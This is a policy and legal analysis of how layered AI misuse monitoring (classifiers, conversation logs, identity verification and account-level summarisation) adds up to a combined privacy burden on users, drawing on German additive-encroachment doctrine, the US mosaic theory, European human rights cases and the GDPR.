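# Assessing the cumulative privacy burden of AI misuse monitoring

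## Misuse monitoring and why its layers might be judged together

Misuse monitoring is the work AI companies do to find and stop people who use their services to cause harm. The harms vary. In February 2026 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, reported banning romance scammers, people posing as law firms and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts that promoted a fake think tank with copied academic work. Other users try to write malicious software or plan violence.

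Companies look for misuse with several systems at once. Each system is a *monitoring layer*, and the layers that apply to the same users form a *stack*. The stack covers all users, few of whom are serious misusers, so nearly all the people being monitored have done nothing wrong. The *cumulative burden* is the stack's total effect on a user's privacy and freedom, including effects that arise only from the combination of layers. It is natural to review layers one at a time, since each has its own purpose, data and engineers, but separate reviews may not be enough to assess the cumulative burden.

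### The four main layers

A *content classifier* is a program that scores a conversation for signs of a particular harm. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs several classifiers at once while the user chats, each built from a Claude model and tuned to one type of violation. If a score is high, the system can add hidden instructions that steer the reply away from malware, for example, or stop the reply altogether. Classifiers miss context because they score each interaction separately, so a harmful pattern spread across a thousand harmless-looking requests produces only low scores.

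*Conversation logging* means storing prompts and answers for some time after the exchange. Reviewers can use the log to see what came before a suspicious message. Anthropic also keeps at least 30 days of data by default for its most capable models because some misuse, according to its *Covered Models*, becomes detectable only across many requests. Flagged data can be kept much longer. For consumer accounts, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a limit of two years for flagged chats and seven years for the scores attached to them.

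*Identity verification* ties an account to a legal person, usually through a government ID and sometimes a live selfie. This makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name. It can also give verified users more access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI gives security researchers who pass an identity check access to capabilities that it denies to ordinary accounts.

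*Account-level analysis* examines many interactions from one account, or from linked accounts, for patterns that no single conversation shows. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. This could be ordinary software testing or one click out of thousands in a scheme to defraud advertisers. Their method first uses a language model to condense each interaction into a short summary. A model then takes hundreds of those summaries and writes a report on the whole account, with a harm rating and pointers to particular interactions that a human can check. Staff who compared the short summaries with the original interactions judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether harm was present.

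The same system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although these were not on the list of harms. The method is attractive because it can flag unlisted harms, but to do so it has to summarise innocent traffic too, which is the privacy problem.

### One conversation, from prompt to police

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his old employer deserves to see the warehouse burn, then asks how fast fire spreads through stacked pallets. He may be angry, writing a novel, or planning arson. The chatbot answers in part or declines. Meanwhile, a classifier scores the exchange, and the system flags it because the score crosses a threshold.

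At OpenAI the next stage is *human review*. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case for closer investigation. If the violation warrants a ban, the man loses this account and any others he holds, and the company tries to stop him from opening new ones, though he can appeal.

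In a few cases, investigators see an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, and OpenAI notifies the police. It may do so even if the user never stated a target, a means or a time. This is *referral*, in which the company passes a private conversation to the authorities without a warrant or request. By this point the case has drawn on the classifier, the log and the account's history, and the referral is more useful to the police if the company also knows who the man is.

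Outsiders cannot tell how rare referrals to law enforcement are. OpenAI made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests or how many users and conversations the figure represents. Child sexual abuse material follows a separate route because US law requires companies to report it once they know of it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026.

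In Florida, deputies arrested a woman at home after Anthropic reported a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). The story rests on an arrest report, and Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) appeared. OpenAI, by contrast, suspended an account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, OpenAI says the chats met its threshold for a ban but not its higher threshold for calling the police. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

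*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and later use by prosecutors. It compares every stage with the original conversation, in which the user wrote only to get an answer. If each stage were compared only with the one before, every step could look small, and nobody would see how far the use of the words had moved from the user's purpose. Similarly, when layers run side by side, each can look small if judged alone, and their combined effect can be missed.

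### How every layer can pass

Lawyers have a standard way of judging an intrusion. The *proportionality test*, which grew out of German public law and which courts in many countries now use in some form, consists of four questions:

1. Does the intrusion have a legitimate aim?
2. Does it serve that aim?
3. Would a milder means do as well?
4. Does the gain justify the burden?

The intrusion has to pass all four tests. For example, a company might keep every chat for 30 days. Preventing fraud and violence is a legitimate aim, and the logs serve it by giving reviewers context (a measure only has to help, not solve the problem). Keeping only the flagged chats would be less intrusive but also less effective, because it would miss advertising fraud in which no single click raises a flag. Most of the disagreement is over the fourth test, because somebody has to decide how much a month of stored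 conversations weighs against the frauds that the logs expose.

In a hypothetical case, a nurse has used an AI service for three months, and four privacy officers each assess one layer of its misuse monitoring. She has asked about lethal doses, because she handles the drugs at work, and about divorce and her husband's drinking.

The officer in charge of classifiers notes that software does the scoring and that no human sees the user's chats unless a flag goes up. The logging officer finds that the text is stored encrypted for 30 days and that few employees can open it. The identity officer finds that a contractor holds the user's passport scan, which contains nothing about what she wrote. The officer for account-level analysis finds that the summaries are short and have the same access protections as the originals. Each officer correctly concludes that the burden of their own layer is light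 and its aim is serious, so all four layers pass.

But the company can now produce a report, under the nurse's legal name, that lists lethal doses, a husband's drinking and a divorce together. If a classifier flags one of the dosage questions, a stranger may read it with the other details in mind. None of the four files describes this combination, because no single layer produces it.

The test went wrong in two places. At the third question, each officer asked whether one layer could be milder while the other three stayed as they were. Nobody asked whether a different set of layers would protect people equally well. At the fourth question, the officers split the burden into four parts, but each officer could weigh one part against all of the misuse. They used the same scammers and would-be attackers to justify the classifier, the log, the passport check and the summaries. Dividing the burden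 while counting the benefit four times will make almost any set of layers look acceptable.

German constitutional lawyers use the term *additive encroachment* for the idea that several individually lawful intrusions can together violate a right. Law written specifically for AI monitoring offers less help. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that monitoring individual queries bears directly on users' privacy and that the law on it lags behind the technology. The paper also finds that fifteen of the twenty mechanisms it examines for governing AI at the point of use already have commercial technology behind them. Providers could therefore add more layers of monitoring, and successive reviewers could approve each one on its own merits.

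### Why a total can mislead

Part of the good case against joint assessment is that layers do not always add to the privacy burden, and some reduce the burden of others. OpenAI has described a child-safety process in which human experts review a conversation only when a classifier has flagged potential abuse. Without the classifier, the company would have to either let humans sample private chats or give up on review. Sumers and colleagues similarly note that their summaries direct reviewers to a handful of relevant interactions, whereas having people read unflagged traffic would raise its own privacy concerns. An identity check can also spare a security researcher the restrictions that apply to anonymous users. Counting layers is therefore a poor way to measure the burden, since a service whose only layer is employees reading chats at random would be worse for privacy than many services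 with four layers.

Another worry is that anyone who dislikes a new safeguard can say "the total is too much," because the total has no unit and no obvious threshold. Critics are then likely to blame the newest layer for everything the company installed earlier, even if it is the most useful and least intrusive layer. Blocking it would harm people outside the argument, such as the targets of a scam or an attack. A finding that the whole is excessive is also harder to act on. An officer who finds a fault in one layer knows what to repair, but one who finds only that the total is excessive still has to work out what to change.

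It seems correct that one layer can reduce the burden of another, but this is a reason to assess the layers together. Separate assessments miss these reductions just as they miss the combined burden. An assessment of the classifier alone, for example, would not record the random human reading that the classifier makes unnecessary. The worry about vague totals is more serious, and only the method of the assessment can address it. Anyone who claims that the combined layers are too burdensome should have to specify which effect they mean, how many people it affects, and which other combination would do better. Without those details, the objection is only a general dislike of surveillance, which may be reasonable but doesn't justify removing a particular safeguard.

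### An invented service, and the order of the work

Companies publish too little to supply every figure that such an assessment needs, so this report uses an invented service. The *example service* is a general-purpose chatbot with 10 million accounts, each holding 20 conversations a month, for a monthly total of 200 million. Of these accounts, 1,000 (one in every 10,000) are used for serious misuse, and the other 9,999,000 are not. If the misusers chat as often as everyone else, their accounts produce 20,000 of the 200 million conversations, and many of those will be about harmless topics such as recipes or homework. The service runs all four monitoring layers on all its users. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for any real company.

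The assessor may be a regulator, the company's own privacy officer or an outside reviewer. Once the assessor knows what legal standard applies, the work goes in this order:

1. List every layer the service runs, with the data it collects, who can see the data and how long the company keeps them.
2. Work out what the layers reveal in combination that none reveals alone.
3. Count the people whom the stack wrongly flags.
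4. Estimate how much lawful use people give up because they believe someone is watching.
5. Measure how much misuse each layer catches or prevents when the others are already running.
6. Search for a less intrusive combination that would protect people as well.
7. Weigh the findings in a single judgement on whether the company may keep the stack as it is, must change it or must drop a layer.

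## How courts add up separate intrusions

Each of the four privacy officers in the nurse's case approved one layer, and nobody looked at the four together. The same can happen in police surveillance. One agency taps a suspect's phone, another films his front door and a third opens his post, each with a legal basis. The Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, took up this problem in 2005. It can strike down statutes and overturn other courts' judgments that violate the Basic Law, the German constitution. Three of its rulings show how additive encroachment works in surveillance cases and how little the doctrine has affected outcomes so far.

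### The GPS receiver in the bomber's car

In 1995 a member of the Antiimperialistische Zelle, a small group that continued the armed struggle after the Red Army Faction gave it up, carried out four bomb attacks. A court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to 13 years for attempted murder. Much of the evidence came from surveillance, and the German Federal Constitutional Court's *BVerfG 2 BvR 581/01* (2005) lists the methods. North Rhine-Westphalia's domestic intelligence service had been filming since 1993, and Hamburg's had been watching his co-defendant's house since 1994. The Federal Criminal Police Office followed him, put a radio beacon on the co-defendant's car and listened to the co-defendant's work radio. Investigators also filmed the entrance to his mother's house, opened his post, and tapped the phones in two homes and a nearby phone box.

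The two men expected this surveillance. They didn't phone each other, they shook off the cars that followed them, and they used a scanner to find two beacons, which they disabled. In December 1995 investigators therefore hid a GPS receiver in the co-defendant's car. It recorded the time, the speed and the position to within fifty metres once a minute, so officers could reconstruct every trip and stop until the arrest in February 1996.

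The bomber complained that no judge had reviewed the measures as a whole. The Düsseldorf court had held that each was lawful and that combining them did not change the nature of any single intrusion. The federal government argued that measures could be combined in too many ways for a statute to do more than restate the principle of proportionality. The federal prosecutor said a bare list of measures was misleading, because investigators had reacted to the men's evasions one at a time and had never set out to compile a profile.

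The Court accepted that the danger was real but rejected the complaint. It held that round-the-clock surveillance is always unconstitutional if the state could use it to build a comprehensive personality profile. But the legislature could assume that ordinary procedural safeguards would prevent this, so combined measures needed no statute of their own. Those safeguards had to be demanding. A prosecutor who requests a measure must know of every other measure that affects the same person, both when making the request and when officers later carry out the measure. Otherwise nobody could notice that the burden has become excessive. The files must record every measure, and prosecutors must use a national register to make sure that two offices are not investigating the same person without knowing of each other. The legislature must monitor whether these safeguards keep up with technology.

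The Court found that the surveillance had stayed within the limits. The receiver recorded only trips in one car, other observation supplemented it mainly at weekends, and little of the surveillance involved listening to speech. The Court also noted that a tracker can make a worse intrusion unnecessary, such as a microphone in the car that records the other passengers. A classifier that makes random human reading unnecessary has the same kind of offsetting benefit. The Court did not check whether the prosecutors had known everything the two intelligence services were doing, though it had just explained why that knowledge matters.

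The man then took his case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against states that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. He lost there too, in *Uzun v. Germany* (2010). But the court held that the state needed more compelling reasons for adding GPS because so much other surveillance was already in place. On this view, the justification required for a new measure depends on the surveillance already in place.

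### Six months of everybody's phone records

The next case concerned a German statute that required telecommunications companies to keep traffic data for six months on virtually everyone, rather than on a particular suspect. Germany had passed the statute to carry out an EU directive. Traffic data records who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not what they said or which websites they visited. Several groups of citizens complained to the Court.

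The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 2 March 2010* (2010) applied the proportionality test. Fighting serious crime is a legitimate aim, and stored records help. The complainants could point to a milder means, the "quick freeze", in which a company starts preserving data only when a concrete suspicion arises. The Court thought this less effective because it cannot recover records already deleted.

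In the last step, the weighing, the Court described a very heavy burden. Anyone who analyses months of contacts, times and places can infer a person's political ties, preferences and weaknesses without reading any messages. Someone who happened to be near a particular phone mast at a particular time might have to explain himself to the police. And because people do not notice the storage, it can give them a vague sense of being watched and discourage them from using their freedoms.

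Even so, the Court did not rule out six months of storage, because many separate companies held the data, the state had no direct access to it, the contents of communications were not stored, and the data was later deleted. The statute failed because its design did not ensure adequate data security, restrict the use of the records tightly enough, or provide sufficient transparency and legal protection, according to *Data retention in its present form is unconstitutional* (2010), the Bundesverfassungsgericht's press release on the ruling. The Court declared the provisions void and ordered companies to delete data that they had collected for the authorities but not yet handed over.

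The passage most relevant to adding up intrusions, which had little to do with this result, appears in the fuller translation published by the German Law Archive (2024). The Court wrote that storage without suspicion must remain an exception, and that it must not combine with other existing files to let the state reconstruct virtually everything its citizens do. A legislature that introduces such storage must therefore exercise "greater restraint" about new collections, taking into account all existing data pools. The Court considered the ban on recording citizens' exercise of freedom in full to be part of Germany's constitutional identity.

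So allowing one database makes the next harder to justify. A later change in the law can also make an existing database harder to justify. The Court could tolerate the phone records partly because German law in principle forbade internet providers to store the sites their customers visited. If parliament later lifted that ban, the case for keeping the phone records would weaken, even if the law on phone records stayed the same.

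### A toolkit in a single statute

From January 2009, a statute gave the Federal Criminal Police Office the new task of averting international terrorism and covert powers to carry it out. Its officers could bug homes, search computers remotely, intercept calls, collect traffic data, attach trackers and use informants. Lawyers, journalists, a doctor, a psychologist and several current and former members of parliament challenged the statute.

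The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016* (2016) accepts all the surveillance powers under review in principle, then assesses each against the right it affects. In one short paragraph, the Court adds that the combined effect of several measures "gives rise to distinct constitutional limits". Surveillance that lasts a long time, covers almost every movement and expression of a person's life and could serve as the basis for a personality profile is incompatible with human dignity. Even when surveillance does not reach that point, the security authorities must coordinate to keep its overall extent limited.

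The Basic Law allows most rights to be limited for a sufficiently good reason, which is why the proportionality test includes a weighing, but it allows no limits on human dignity. Near-total surveillance of a person violates that dignity, so no terrorist threat, however grave, can justify it, and the test's four questions no longer apply.

The combined intrusion can also matter well below the ceiling. The Court noted that the power to observe people outside the home covers everything from a single photograph to months of secret recording. If officers combine these methods to capture as many of a person's words and movements as possible, the intrusion becomes particularly serious and needs a correspondingly strong justification.

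Many of the powers failed because of their own individual defects. The statute let officers bug homes to target a suspect's contacts. It allowed some surveillance based on predictions drawn from general experience instead of specific facts. It had no rule to protect intimate conversations during observation outside the home, and it did not require a judge's advance approval for several methods. The Court immediately struck down two provisions and let the other defective ones remain in force until June 2018 at the latest, some under extra conditions.

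### One person or a whole society

Additive encroachment concerns several intrusions on one person, such as the bomber, whereas the surveillance overall account concerns all the surveillance that a society is under. A paper for a committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, traces the overall account to the 2010 passage on existing data pools, which the law professor Alexander Roßnagel developed into a proposal he called *Überwachungs-Gesamtrechnung*. Pohle (2019), in *Freiheitsbestandsanalyse statt Überwachungs-Gesamtrechnung*, explains that such an account covers the social dimension of state surveillance as well as the cumulative effect of intrusions.

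The burden on society as a whole can be small when the burden on one person is severe, and the reverse is also possible. If a country's police follow, film and bug one dissident and leave everyone else alone, the total for society is tiny, but the dissident's rights are severely violated. If a state instead logs everybody's calls, car journeys and bank transfers in separate databases that officials rarely open, each citizen may have little to complain of, but a source can no longer meet a journalist without leaving a trace somewhere.

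A related question is whether a measure becomes worse because it affects many people. Buchholz (2024), in *Additive Grundrechtseingriffe in der Fallbearbeitung*, calls this horizontal accumulation and distinguishes it from the doctrine, which concerns the burden on one person. A chatbot's monitoring stack raises both issues because it applies every layer to each of millions of users. An assessor should record the two separately. The nurse's file affects one person, and that effect doesn't become milder because most users have less revealing files. A slight effect on each of ten million people also doesn't add up to a grave violation of any one of them. How to assess the burden on society as a whole is a question for the final judgement.

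### Which intrusions belong in the sum

German lawyers agree that the intrusions must affect the same person, and nearly all of them also require the effects to overlap in time. The orders can have different dates; in the GPS case, the earliest filming began more than two years before the tracker was installed. Most of the other conditions are disputed, and Buchholz's article for law students clearly explains the disagreements.

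The hardest question is whether the intrusions must all affect the same right. In Germany's Basic Law, one article protects the home, another protects telecommunications, and a general right of personality covers much of the rest. Alexander Brade, who wrote a dissertation on additive encroachment at Leipzig, adds intrusions together only if they affect the same right, since otherwise the doctrine would spread without limit. Buchholz objects that this would exclude the most obvious case. A microphone in a man's living room and a tap on his phone both take away his privacy, but they fall under different articles. Buchholz would instead ask whether the rights serve the same protective purpose. That seems the better rule, and it fits the Federal Constitutional Court's decisions. The Court has accepted that several minor intrusions into protected areas can together become a serious one, and in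 the GPS case it considered phone taps alongside tracking.

Scholars also disagree about whether intrusions must share an aim to be counted together. Some require it, but an authority could then avoid having two measures counted together by giving them different official purposes, such as one for fraud and one for violence. The Court has not insisted on a common aim. It once examined the combined burden of a prison sentence and a court-ordered confinement for treatment or public protection, while stating expressly that the two have different purposes. Brade and Buchholz both require only that the measures share an aim or have comparable effects on the person.

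Brade would, in exceptional cases, count an intrusion that has already ended if its consequences continue or if it was very severe. This matters for any intrusion that leaves a record, because officials may still watch a recording years after the filming stopped.

Surveillance often comes from several authorities, as it did in the GPS case. The prevailing view, which both men share, is that their measures count together, because the person bears the same burden whoever imposes it. This is fairly simple within Germany, where German courts apply German rights to German measures. But where EU law leaves a member state no discretion, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies, so one person's total burden can be subject to two bills of rights.

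Benz (2024), in *Additive Überwachungsmaßnahmen*, a study of parallel surveillance measures, distinguishes *measures* from *powers*. The GPS ruling was about measures that officers had actually taken against a man, so the judges could look at what had been recorded and on which days. The 2016 ruling was about statutory powers, which require a judge to imagine which combinations the statute permits and how bad the worst of them would be. Reviewing a monitoring stack involves both, since the layers are already running but no one has examined most of what they could reveal about a given user.

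### How the sum changes the test

Buchholz proposes two rounds. A court first puts each measure through the ordinary test. If all of them pass, it applies a test of *overall proportionality*, in which the same four questions refer to the bundle:

- The court lists the aims of all the measures, because it will need them for the weighing.
- It asks whether the measures still work in combination. They may not, if one cancels another, as when a patrol car parked outside the house warns a suspect whose phone officers are tapping.
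- It looks for a different bundle that would do as well with less burden, or for a measure that could go without any loss.
- It weighs the person's whole loss of freedom against the whole gain.

This corrects both errors in the nurse's case, because the benefit is counted only once and the search for a milder means covers whole bundles of measures. Buchholz does not expect courts to find superfluous measures often, because different measures usually complement each other.

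Weighing the benefits of combined surveillance against its intrusiveness is less helpful than it sounds, because both increase as measures are added. Several measures with one aim tend to work better than one alone, which strengthens the state's case. In an example Buchholz models on the bomber, combined surveillance makes investigators more likely to find proof but leaves the suspect hardly any unobserved space. He doesn't say which consideration outweighs the other.

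In tax law, the Court has reviewed the combined burden of income tax and trade tax and found a total of about 57 per cent constitutional. The two taxes can be added because both are shares of the same income. A phone tap and a camera have no common unit, so the only way to state their combined burden is to describe what someone could learn from the two together but not from either alone.

### When nobody has broken a rule

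When each measure is lawful on its own but their combined burden is not, it is hard to say who is responsible. Buchholz points out that the state can usually fix the problem in several ways, such as dropping one measure or softening all of them. He leaves this choice to the legislature on democratic grounds, so the Court should declare the total burden incompatible with the Basic Law and oblige parliament to reduce it, without choosing a provision to annul.

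The GPS ruling places the duty earlier, on the prosecutor who is about to order the next measure. This suits an ongoing investigation better, because parliament would act too late to protect the suspect and because one identifiable official has the file. It is also the more practical of the two ideas. An official can be at fault for failing to find out what other measures are under way, even if each measure he ordered was lawful.

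Judging by these three cases, the doctrine has had little practical effect. The combined burden of the intrusions did not decide any of them. The bomber lost, the data retention law was struck down for poor security and loose rules on use, and the police powers were struck down one by one for their own faults. The duties to keep full records and to coordinate may restrain investigators before a case reaches court, which a list of annulled statutes would not show, but the judgments contain no evidence that they do.

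Linzbach began her dissertation, *Additiver Grundrechtseingriff und informationelle Selbstbestimmung* (2026), convinced that she needed to develop an additive test for surveillance, but concluded that she had been hunting a "phantom". Citizens may argue in politics that surveillance adds up to too much, she writes, but that belief is not a suitable basis for interpreting rights in a way that is bound by law. In her view, critics of growing surveillance, like people who complain about too many laws, select some facts and present a political aim in legal terms.

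This is a good argument against a judge who strikes down a statute because there is too much surveillance these days, since that gives no rule anyone could follow. It is a weaker argument against the duties in the GPS ruling, because whether a prosecutor knew about a phone tap is a question of fact. The ban on total surveillance falls in between. It is a clear rule, but its threshold is very vague. The GPS case shows only that filming, shadowing, beacons, phone taps, opened letters and a GPS receiver together did not reach it.

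### The American mosaic

American lawyers know a similar idea as the *mosaic theory*. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to conduct one. Courts have traditionally considered separately whether each step of an investigation is a search. If following a car on a public road for an hour is not a search, neither is following it for another hour. Under the mosaic theory, steps that are not searches individually can together amount to one.

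The theory came to prominence through Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner whom police suspected of dealing cocaine. They attached a GPS tracker to his wife's car after their warrant had expired and followed the car for 28 days. A federal appeals court overturned his conviction in 2010. The court reasoned that an observer learns little about a woman from a single visit to a gynaecologist, but might infer that she is pregnant if she also goes to a baby shop a few weeks later.

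In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court's outcome, but the majority relied on the much simpler ground that the police had physically attached a device to someone's property to gather information. The mosaic theory appears only in separate opinions, in which five of the nine justices said that long-term tracking can invade privacy even without a trespass. Justice Samuel Alito thought four weeks was certainly too long but declined to say at what point the tracking had become too long.

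*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) came closer to the mosaic theory. Investigators of a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's phone location records, containing 12,898 points, from his network operator without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was a search. It held that obtaining seven days of records was enough to count as a search, and did not decide whether obtaining fewer would be. Its reasoning depends heavily on how much a long record of movements reveals, which resembles the mosaic theory, but the Court did not adopt the theory by name and lawyers disagree about whether it did so in substance.

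In the American cases, courts mostly add up intrusions by one method over time. German courts also add up intrusions by different methods and agencies, so their cases more closely resemble that of a user whose chats are classified and logged and whose identity is checked on the same day.

The law professor Orin Kerr argues against the theory in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). He asks how long surveillance must last before a mosaic exists, and whether the count starts again after a week's pause. He asks which techniques count together, and whether it matters if two police forces each did half the surveillance. It is also unclear whether the search happens when police collect the data or only when somebody analyses it. If lawful tracking becomes an unlawful search on day 28, a court must decide whether the earlier evidence is tainted too. Kerr thinks judges cannot answer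 these questions consistently while the technology keeps changing, and that they should keep to the step-by-step method and leave the rest to legislation.

German scholars have argued about largely the same questions for two decades, which suggests that the difficulties Kerr identified are real and not just American. Some of them depend on the setting, however. A detective has to know on day 27 whether he needs a warrant by tomorrow, and a trial judge has to admit or exclude a particular piece of evidence. Someone reviewing a permanent system has neither problem, because its retention periods and methods are fixed in advance and the remedy is to change them. But anyone assessing a stack of techniques still has to decide first which ones count together.

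### Safeguards that count in the other direction

Assessing intrusions together can reveal a burden that is hidden when each is assessed separately, but it can also help the state. *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in May 2021, arose from Edward Snowden's disclosures about American and British intelligence. Campaign groups and journalists complained about bulk interception, in which British agencies collected large volumes of communications passing through internet cables and then searched them.

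The European Court of Human Rights treated bulk interception as one process with several stages. The agency first intercepts and briefly keeps the traffic. It then applies selectors, such as an email address, to pick out communications of interest. Analysts examine what is left, and the agency keeps and uses the results and may share them. The right to private life applies throughout, but the intrusion grows from stage to stage, and so does the need for safeguards. The intrusion is slight for the many people whose messages a computer discards and serious for the few whose messages an analyst reads.

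Because the Court saw bulk interception as a single process, it could ask for "end-to-end safeguards" and assess them together. An independent body should authorise the operation at the outset, the agency should assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, and the operation should be supervised while it runs and independently reviewed afterwards. Bulk interception does not in itself violate the Convention if the system as a whole contains enough protection against abuse.

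The Court found that Britain's system fell short in three ways. A government minister authorised the interception, rather than somebody independent of the executive. Warrant applications did not describe the categories of selectors that analysts would use. Analysts could also use selectors linked to a particular individual without prior internal approval. The Court thought well of the commissioner who supervised the system and the tribunal that heard complaints, but found that they could not make up for these gaps. In a separate opinion, Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque called the ruling far too lenient and warned that it opened the way to mass surveillance in Europe.

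His worry is reasonable. If a government can offset more interception with more oversight, a holistic assessment may end up approving programmes that would have failed a stricter test at the first stage. The ruling partly addresses this, because the Court refused to let good review at the end excuse the lack of independent approval at the beginning. A safeguard should get credit only for the particular harm it reduces. Recording which employees opened the nurse's file deserves some credit because it may deter snooping, but it does not remove the divorce from the file.

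## How far these principles bind private AI companies

Every complaint in those cases was against a state. Chatbot companies are private, and in most countries the constitution does not bind them directly. The nurse therefore cannot ask Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to review the four systems that together produced a file on her. But courts may interpret ordinary private law in light of fundamental rights, and they may hold a government responsible for monitoring it demanded. Data protection law applies to companies directly, and an assessor in Europe will rely mainly on it.

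### Rights between private parties

In Germany, fundamental rights have *indirect effect* between private parties. The idea comes from a 1958 case about Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official who called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, the director of the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. Two film companies obtained an injunction against Lüth under a vague civil code clause on acting contrary to good morals. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned it because the civil court had neglected Lüth's freedom of speech when it interpreted the clause. Lüth and the film companies owed each other no constitutional duties, but the civil court was part of the state and had to respect his rights.

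The effect is stronger when one side has much more power. In 2018 the Court ruled on the case of a football fan whom a club had banned from stadiums across Germany. It held that organisers who open an event to the general public need an objective reason to exclude someone if doing so cuts that person off from a considerable part of social life. The fan lost because the club had good enough grounds to expect trouble. A year later the Court added that a company's duties can approach or even equal the state's, particularly if the company is dominant or provides the setting for public communication. In 2021 Germany's highest civil court held that Facebook may set stricter rules than the law does, but must tell users before it blocks their accounts, give reasons and let them reply.

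A banned chatbot user could make a similar argument, though a private chat is not public communication and the company also has rights, including the freedom to run a business. The courts in these rulings did not assess the combined burden of a company's separate measures. A court could do so, since a fair balance of interests ought to include the user's whole burden, but that would be a new step.

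The European Court of Human Rights has decided a closer case, about a private company reading chats. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer, lost his job after his employer read messages to his brother and fiancée on a work account. In 2017 the Court held that Romania had failed to protect his private life. Its courts should have asked whether he had received notice, how far the monitoring went, what reasons the employer had, whether a milder method was available and what the consequences were. These questions are nearly the proportionality test. However, the duty falls on the state, so a user must first lose in the national courts and then wait years for a ruling from Strasbourg.

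### When a government is behind the monitoring

Constitutional review is much easier to obtain when a statute orders a company to monitor. In its data retention judgment, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated storage by phone companies as an intrusion by the state because parliament had required it.

American courts have gone somewhat further. Federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs after serious accidents and allowed tests after some other incidents. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered the optional tests too, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and made clear that it favoured them and wanted access to the results. The Court then found the tests reasonable. Under this rule, the Fourth Amendment might cover an AI company's scanning of chats if the company installs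 a particular classifier at an agency's urging and hands over the results, but it does not cover scanning done purely to protect the company's own business.

US law on child sexual abuse material requires providers to report what they find but expressly does not require them to look for it. Several federal appeals courts have relied on the absence of a duty to search when treating providers' scans as private searches. If Congress made the scans compulsory, defendants would argue that each one was a warrantless government search. Oddly, then, the monitoring a company chooses for itself gets the least constitutional scrutiny.

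Informal pressure is hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users complained that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case largely because the plaintiffs could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible. A chatbot user would face the same difficulty with every layer. If the government had demanded only the identity check, a court might review that check and leave out the other three layers, repeating the mistake of the four privacy officers. The German reasoning about existing data pools offers a way to avoid this, because a parliament that wants to order identity checks would have to consider the chat logs that companies already keep.

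### Purposes, necessity and the balance of interests

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies as well as public bodies, including foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It contains no rule on cumulative burden, but an assessor can use its ordinary provisions to assess much of that burden.

Under the principle of *purpose limitation* in Article 5, a company may collect personal data only for specified, explicit purposes and may not later use it in a way incompatible with them. Suppose the nurse's provider scanned her passport to stop banned users from returning. Printing her legal name on a report about her chats is a different use, and the company has to explain why it is compatible with the first. If the stated purpose were as broad as "safety", it would cover both uses and the question of compatibility would not arise. An older version of Anthropic's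 *Privacy Policy* groups misuse, fraud, abuse and "other trust and safety protocols" in a single entry. An assessor should ask for the purpose of each transfer of data between layers, because that is where its use is most likely to drift from the original purpose.

The same article requires *data minimisation*, which means that a company may process only the data it needs for its purpose. That need depends on what data the company already has. If short summaries are enough to detect advertising fraud, the company may no longer need the full text of every chat for that purpose. A company therefore cannot properly apply the rule to one layer without looking at the others.

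Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis. For misuse monitoring this is usually Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing that is necessary for a *legitimate interest* unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override it. The company identifies the interest, shows that it needs the data, and weighs its interest against those of the people concerned and their rights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, treats the provision as neither a last resort nor an automatic choice in its draft *Guidelines 1/2024* (October 2024).

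The law firm summary *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interests*, from Matheson, lists the factors in the balance as the nature of the data, the context, any further consequences, what people reasonably expect, and rights other than privacy, such as freedom of expression. These factors are broad enough to include a company's other monitoring measures. Storing chats for a month has different consequences if a classifier also selects which ones staff will read and a passport scan identifies the users. The National Law Review reports the Board's caution that some security measures involve extensive analysis of what people write, which affects the balance.

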